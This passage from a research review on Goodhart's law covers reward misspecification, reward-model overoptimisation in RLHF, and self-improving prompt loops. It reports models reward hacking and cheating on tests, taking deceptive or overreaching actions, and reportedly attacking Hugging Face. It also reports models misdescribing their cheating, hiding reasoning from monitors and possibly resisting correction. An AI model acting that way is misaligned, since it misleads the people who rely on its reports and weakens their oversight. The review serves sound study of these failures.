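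In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one path such a system could take, with starting values chosen for illustration.

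| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the total value rise together. Once all four attributes reach 5, further gains in revenue and engagement lower the total. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy but reducing the total by almost 2.

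The loss in this table is limited because no attribute falls below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that without such a floor, full optimisation of the proxy will push total value below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. That condition is typically met when each attribute brings diminishing returns or gets harder to raise as it increases.

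The result assumes that the attributes compete. If a system could raise revenue without using anything that diversity needs, leaving diversity out of the reward would do no harm. The result also assumes that optimisation runs to its end. In the table, a system that stopped halfway would have done some good.

A system could avoid the problem by leaving every attribute the reward omits unchanged, but that is hard when there are many and nobody has listed them. People could instead revise the reward as they go. At the start of the table, the system should raise revenue and engagement because they are scarce. Once each reaches 5, people should stop the system or change its reward.

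Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regularly revising a system's reward can guarantee improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes no resources, lets people change its reward, and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. The guarantee therefore depends on people who can see the attributes missing from the reward, and the system's own score can't replace their checks.

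### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Because the pattern in the table is common in reinforcement learning, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a general explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probability of reaching each next state.

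They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which total reward rises fastest, and the error in a proxy is the angle between its direction and the true reward's.

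A walker in a fenced field is supposed to go as far north as possible but has a faulty compass that shows north-east as north. In the open field, every step north-east also takes the walker further north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. To get further north-east, the walker has to follow the fence east-south-east, and every 10 metres along it gains 3.8 metres by the faulty compass but loses 3.8 metres of true north.

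Similarly, when training starts inside the shape and the angle is less than 90 degrees, improving the proxy improves the true reward at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, such as a limit on how often it can take some action, it can only move along that side, and the true reward may begin to fall. The proxy keeps rising, so the agent's score does not show any fall in the true reward.

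Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should end when:

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

For the walker, the length is 1. In the open field, each metre walked gains a full metre in the compass direction, which is more than sin 45°, or 0.71, so the walker continues. Along the fence, each metre gains only 0.38, so the walker stops. Continuing along the fence would lose ground in at least one possible true direction within 45 degrees of the compass reading.

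The rule depends on a good estimate of θ. A walker who believed the compass was off by at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34, keep following the fence and lose ground. If θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The boat-racing agent could not have calculated θ from its points, however long it played. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from what is known about how the proxy was learned.

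In experiments with randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That share depends on how the experimenters generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems behave this way. With a correct θ, the stopping rule prevented every such fall. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

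In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use results about Goodhart's law to argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a proxy becomes harmful. More optimisation may do harm if very large errors in the proxy are much more common than very large true values, but it can stay useful if such errors are rarer. Telling which case applies would require a mathematical description of what people want, which nobody has.

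Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complicated preferences can go wrong in many ways. They infer this from the complexity of preferences and haven't measured the errors. People who can't predict when optimising a proxy will start to cause harm may still notice when it does, as the content recommender's designers could by checking diversity. But Maier and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system might by then resist correction, so they want a limit on optimisation set beforehand.

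### Whether more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this worry in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, but in some tests by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations.

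For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly when the agents switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This can raise the average speed even though the stationary car never arrives. For example, if 19 cars speed up from 20 to 22 metres per second and the twentieth stands still, the average rises from 20 to 20.9.

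In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. A designer who had watched the smaller traffic agents would have had little reason to doubt the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but each detector performed near or below chance on at least one task.

The results were mixed. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents generally did better on both the proxy and the game's own score. In the insulin task, larger agents kept the patient safer but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money, but it would have been an improvement for a patient who cared only about health.

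Later studies of language models have not found a consistent trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tests of individual features and held back tests that combined those features. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because a weaker model might have honestly tried to build the whole program but failed to make its parts work together.

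In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. The coding company Cursor reported that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Results on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Rogero sees a clearer trend toward more elaborate hacks.

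### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

With language models, reward hacking usually means passing a test in a way its designers didn't intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort hacks by what the model exploits. A model may raise its score with superficial features, such as length, or find a shortcut to an answer that looks right. It may also exploit the evaluator's weaknesses or interfere with the tests themselves.

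The rate of reward hacking varies widely with the model and the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yet the later Claude Opus 4.6 attempted it in about 80% of its runs on an early version of another programming benchmark, according to METR figures that Rogero cites. Rogero also describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, in which Cursor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. A score on such a benchmark would greatly overstate what the model could do on a new problem.

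Models seem more likely to hack rewards when tasks are harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began exploiting flaws on harder versions. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to seem to have completed them. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power. But hacking for a score can also cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

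The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must break into simulated systems but stay within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

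### Pursuing a proxy knowingly

A system that optimises the wrong proxy can still estimate accurately how well it is doing on that proxy. The boat agent's estimate could have been a perfect prediction of points, and the agent had no information about anything else. The estimate is wrong only if someone reads it as a judgement of the agent's racing.

A language model has much more information, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and receives its instructions in words. It may correctly judge that a shortcut breaks the rules, goes against the user's wishes and will score well, and still take it. Better calibration would not change its behaviour in that case, because its judgements are already correct.

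Rogero describes the most direct evidence, an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and about what the program grading it would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed. Ignorance of the difference can't easily explain this, because the researchers had taught the model about both. However, beliefs instilled this way may not work quite like those a model acquires normally.

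Models' written reasoning gives further evidence. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledged the rules of a game and dismissed legitimate moves before breaking them. It also argues that the hacks must be deliberate because a model that hacks once almost always does so again. This argument is weaker because a player who has misunderstood a rule will also keep breaking it.

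If models cheated only because they didn't know what people wanted, telling them should help. METR tried this in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

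None of the instructions brought the rate below 70%. This suggests that the main problem wasn't a lack of information about what the user wanted, although a model can accept a rule against cheating without recognising that its own method counts as cheating.

AISI's interviews with models partly support that second possibility. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably acknowledge them and called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. The limits of a hacking exercise are easier to misread than a plain request not to cheat. Rogero also notes that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

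A model that calls its cheating acceptable may believe it or may be defending itself, and its answer alone doesn't show which. The difference matters because clearer rules can correct a misunderstanding, but a model that already understands the rules needs different training, or tests that are harder to exploit. Reading the model's reasoning can help to tell the two apart, but AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the actions AISI classed as cheating. Rogero adds that a model trained to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag can learn to hide that reasoning and keep hacking.

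## Training against a learned model of human approval

The makers of CoastRunners wrote its scoring rules by hand. Nobody can write comparable rules for judging whether an answer is helpful, so developers of language models learn a scoring rule from people's judgements and then train the language model to raise its score. Like the game's score, the learned score is a proxy, and it can keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

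### From comparisons to a reward

A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of such choices, developers train a network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them.

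Developers can optimise the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Both methods move toward answers that were rare in the comparisons, so the reward model has had little data to learn from there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues that predicting existing comparisons well is not enough, and that a reward model must also be reliable on the answers that optimisation leads to.

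Researchers measure how far the answers have moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the probability of an answer after optimisation and Q its probability before, then:

KL = Σ P(answer) × ln [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

Suppose a model answers curtly half the time and politely half the time, and training raises the polite share to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence.

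### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far developers can optimise a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

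The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Gold scores are measured in standard deviations from the original model's average. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

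The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Its proxy score is 1.2d because proxy scores in the experiment rose roughly in proportion to d.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
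| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 3.13 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 answers. Sampling 60,000 answers takes about 400 times as much computation and lowers the gold score by a third, while the proxy score rises from 2.40 to 3.80. An operator who saw only the proxy column could not tell where the gold score peaked.

The overestimate is the sum of two terms. The first, 0.2d, comes from the different slopes at the start, and Gao and colleagues attribute it to regressional Goodhart, the optimizer's curse. The second, 0.25d², causes the decline, and they attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

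These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge among 10 answers (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), a tornado among 100 (0.90, −0.34) and a pothole among 30,000 (0.95, 0.55). The gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do.

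Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The language model's size had little effect on overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

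Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did before producing the same improvement or the same harm. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it works well within either one.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

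### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The theory behind the formula treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If optimisation starts from a model whose answers are chosen independently of the rewards and stays within K, it can gain at most σ√(2K). The comparisons also limit the gain, because they involve at most 2M answers. Even someone who learned the exact reward of each could gain at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) by choosing the best.

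The lower of the two limits applies. K should therefore grow in step with ln M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger K may lead to optimising the proxy's errors. The formula also implies that the gain grows slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach, with n up to 8,192. These peaks followed √(ln M) much more closely than M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over plain ln M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M 99.0%, and with noisy labels ln M did slightly better. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger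 proxies.

The formula gives the height of the peak but doesn't explain the fall after it. In the theory, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so it already includes the kind of shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommended. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, but this isn't guaranteed for real reward models. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or with reinforcement learning that changes the language model.

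### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether more optimisation helps depends partly on how often the proxy is very wrong. Suppose that:

proxy = goal + error

where the error is independent of the goal and both average 0. If both are normal, more optimisation still helps, as in the earlier discussion of Goodhart's curse, so this case can't explain why the gold scores fell.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. An answer with a proxy score of 10 might be worth 5 with an error of 5, or worth 0 with an error of 10. If the goal and the error are both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. But if the goal has the same distribution and the probability density of a large error x is proportional to 1/x⁴, the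 second is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. A search for high scores then finds mostly answers with large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens as someone keeps only a smaller and smaller top share of options by proxy score:

| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
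| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top options, a higher proxy score eventually goes with a lower goal |

They call it a weak Goodhart's law when more optimisation is merely useless and a strong one when it does harm. A high overall correlation between proxy and goal offers less protection than it seems to. Their rough rule for power-law errors is that a correlation of 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14% of options but no smaller share, and that keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. In one of their examples, though, the harm began much later than this rule suggests.

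In the worst case, the error is no longer independent of the goal. It still averages 0 and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. Stricter selection then makes outcomes worse without limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the KL divergence small may not prevent this when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in 100 million is worthless but scores 1,000 by mistake. If training raises its frequency to one in 1,000, the average score rises by 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 because nearly all the answers stay the same. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1,000 would be so rare that raising its frequency to one in 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 500.

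By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent, the true value can rise without bound as the limit on KL loosens. They examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the problem, though they couldn't check every possible sequence.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the falling gold scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent of quality, because the features that inflate an answer's score also make the answer worse. Excessive length would be one such feature. Errors can also mislead training even if they average 0 at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, so the highest scores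 go to mediocre answers that are overrated by chance. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if the errors are also independent of quality.

### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward, so developers still need to know how far they can safely train the model on that reward.

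A strong penalty can also block real improvements. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that with a single reward model they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly reduced performance.

An ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, did better than a single one. One rule scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, and another by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules use the same pessimism that helps programs learning from a fixed record. A quarter of the gold model's labels were also deliberately made wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Neither pessimistic rule overoptimised in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, but a plain average of the five scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement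 learning the pessimistic rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance only slightly.

Reward models built on the same pretrained language model, however, are likely to share its mistakes. To test this with human comparisons, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from different random seeds and built five reward models on each. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for one summarisation task had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet in two of the three tasks, reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best.

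Ensembles of reward models with varied pretraining worked better than those without it, but neither kind caught errors that all members shared. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and a chat assistant overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

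Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much each added judge is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one test, four AI judges were worth about 1.5. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and they show that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

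Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge scored it 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer to a maths problem.

Fresh human labels are one source of outside evidence. Developers collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same throughout. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the final gold score is then βd ln k higher than with a single round, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining in rounds does not reduce the part of the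 overestimate that comes from the optimizer's curse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. Continuing from the previous round's language model was riskier than restarting from the original, because a model that had overoptimised early often failed to recover.

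Wolf and colleagues also used a gold model for the labels, so their results don't show what happens when people misjudge the answers. Gao and colleagues call the same omission the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. New labels from people fooled in the same way would have kept rewarding this behavior.

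### Who is mistaken

When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, training is making the language model worse, and an operator who reads the rising proxy score as progress is mistaken. This doesn't show that the language model overrates its own answers, because the proxy score comes from a different network and the language model may never receive it as an input. Evidence about the model's self-assessment would have to come from elsewhere, such as its stated confidence, which training can also distort.

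The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits that got the rubbish there, and those habits may concern rubbish and bins but not reward. Similarly, a language model trained on a reward model that scores long answers too highly may acquire a habit of writing them without believing that they are better or knowing that anything is scoring them. Turner accepted that a system could come to seek reward but denied that training it with reward implies that it will.

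Maier and colleagues criticise the related assumption that training produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective. A network of limited size, trained on limited data by an imperfect search, will fall short of the best possible result. This criticism concerns how well the model scores, whereas Turner's point would apply even to a model with a perfect score, since it might have reached that score through habits alone.

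One reply to Turner is that a capable model can learn what its grader rewards, and training will then favour aiming at the reward wherever that scores better than acting from habit. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. The o3 experiment described earlier gives this some support. High scores can't show whether a particular model is aiming at the reward, because a model that writes long answers from habit can earn exactly the same reward as one that writes them to please the reward model.

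Turner's argument also hardly applies to best-of-n sampling, where a program compares the answers' scores and returns the highest-scoring answer. The combined system optimises the reward, whatever the language model's own goals are. If that system reported the winning score as its estimate of quality, the estimate would be far too high. With 60,000 samples in the earlier table, it would report 3.80 for answers worth 0.66, even though the language model had made no estimate.

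## Systems that keep the changes that raise their own score

Best-of-n sampling starts afresh with each prompt, but some systems use the same rule to choose among versions of themselves, starting each round from the previous winner. A language model proposes changes to its own instructions, memory or tools, a program scores each version on a small set of tasks, and the system keeps changes that raise the score. Developers often use the same score to measure progress, but it tends to overstate the winner's performance because of the optimizer's curse.

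### A model that rewrites its own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang studied loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. Most of their runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they ask for. On Banking77, it matches bank customers' messages to 77 intents, and on GSM8K it solves school maths problems.

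Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." It then repeated these steps, usually 20 times:

1. The model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples that it got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. A program scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stays the same throughout the run.
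4. If the best new version scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction.

Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also set aside 600 items that the loop never used, and in some runs they scored every rewrite on them. On TREC, at least 75% of first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and the task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

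### How much of an apparent advantage is real

Suppose the true effects of the candidates in a round have a standard deviation of s, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of e. Let κ be the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, which is 1.03 for four. The best-scoring candidate then compares with the average candidate as follows:

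apparent advantage = κ × √(s² + e²)

real share of it = s² / (s² + e²)

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

With four candidates, a true spread of 2 points and noise of 10 points, the winner appears to be 10.5 points better than the average candidate. The real share is 4/104, so only 0.4 of those points are real and the other 10.1 are luck. More test items help because four times as many items halve the noise:

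| Selection items | Noise | Apparent advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | 10.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 64 | 5 points | 5.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |

Hu and Tang tested the formula on nine combinations of model, task and software. On average, its estimate of the real share of the winner's apparent advantage was off by about 6 percentage points. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of that advantage was real.

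A loop can get steadily worse while every change it accepts shows a gain. Suppose every rewrite lowers true accuracy by 2 points, the noise is again 10 points, and each round uses new test items. At least one of the four candidates will outscore the current instruction in 89% of rounds. The accepted changes will show an average gain of nearly 10 points, while true accuracy falls by about 1.8 points a round.

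Most systems reuse their test items, which makes bad changes harder to accept. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its score, and later candidates have to beat it. If the current instruction is right half the time but got 11 of the 16 items, a new one that is right 60% of the time will usually get 9 or 10 and lose. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can block good rewrites as well as harmful ones, and the inflated score stays in the log.

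Their data fit this account, though they did not isolate the cause. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted after an earlier success were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the model gives for fresh items. In a trial on TREC with 64 items and only three runs of each kind, drawing new items each round doubled the number of accepted changes but cut the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

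### What the selection score showed and what the model gained

Hu and Tang then committed in writing to five hypotheses before starting a larger study, which had eight runs for each combination of task, model and method. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance. "Excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
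|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was therefore 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The difference was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it was just short of significance.

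The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions, and they did on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. Hu and Tang also expected the 16-item loops on Banking77 to end up worse than they started, as in their earlier runs. The loops lost 0.6 points on average, which could easily be chance, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance, also failed.

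A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, its selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77. GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, had the same problem. With a strong starting instruction and 16 items, its scores rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

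A developer who read only these scores would think the system had improved much more than it had, and might give it harder work or less supervision as a result. A system that used the scores to decide whether its changes were working would make the same mistake. As with best-of-n sampling, the misleading score comes from the program that selects the highest-scoring candidate, not from the language model.

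A small selection set can still be enough to find good instructions. When GEPA started from one sentence and had a fixed number of evaluations, it built 91 candidate programs with a 16-item selection set but only 9 with a 256-item set, and the real gains did not differ significantly. For MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, using 256 items instead of 16 raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points but took 16 times as many evaluations.

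### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious response is to require more evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried a significance test at the 5% level, which needs at least five wins and no losses against the current instruction. They also tried choosing a candidate on half of the items and accepting it only if it won on the other half. In another method, they used a Bayesian rule to shrink the scores, based on the effects of rewrites in earlier trial runs.

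None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and the split-half rule 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on TREC. The significance test accepted only one change across eight runs with the larger model.

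*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) is more favourable to strict rules. PACE compares the new and current versions on the same problems and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever only the current one is, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row for the new version are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs.

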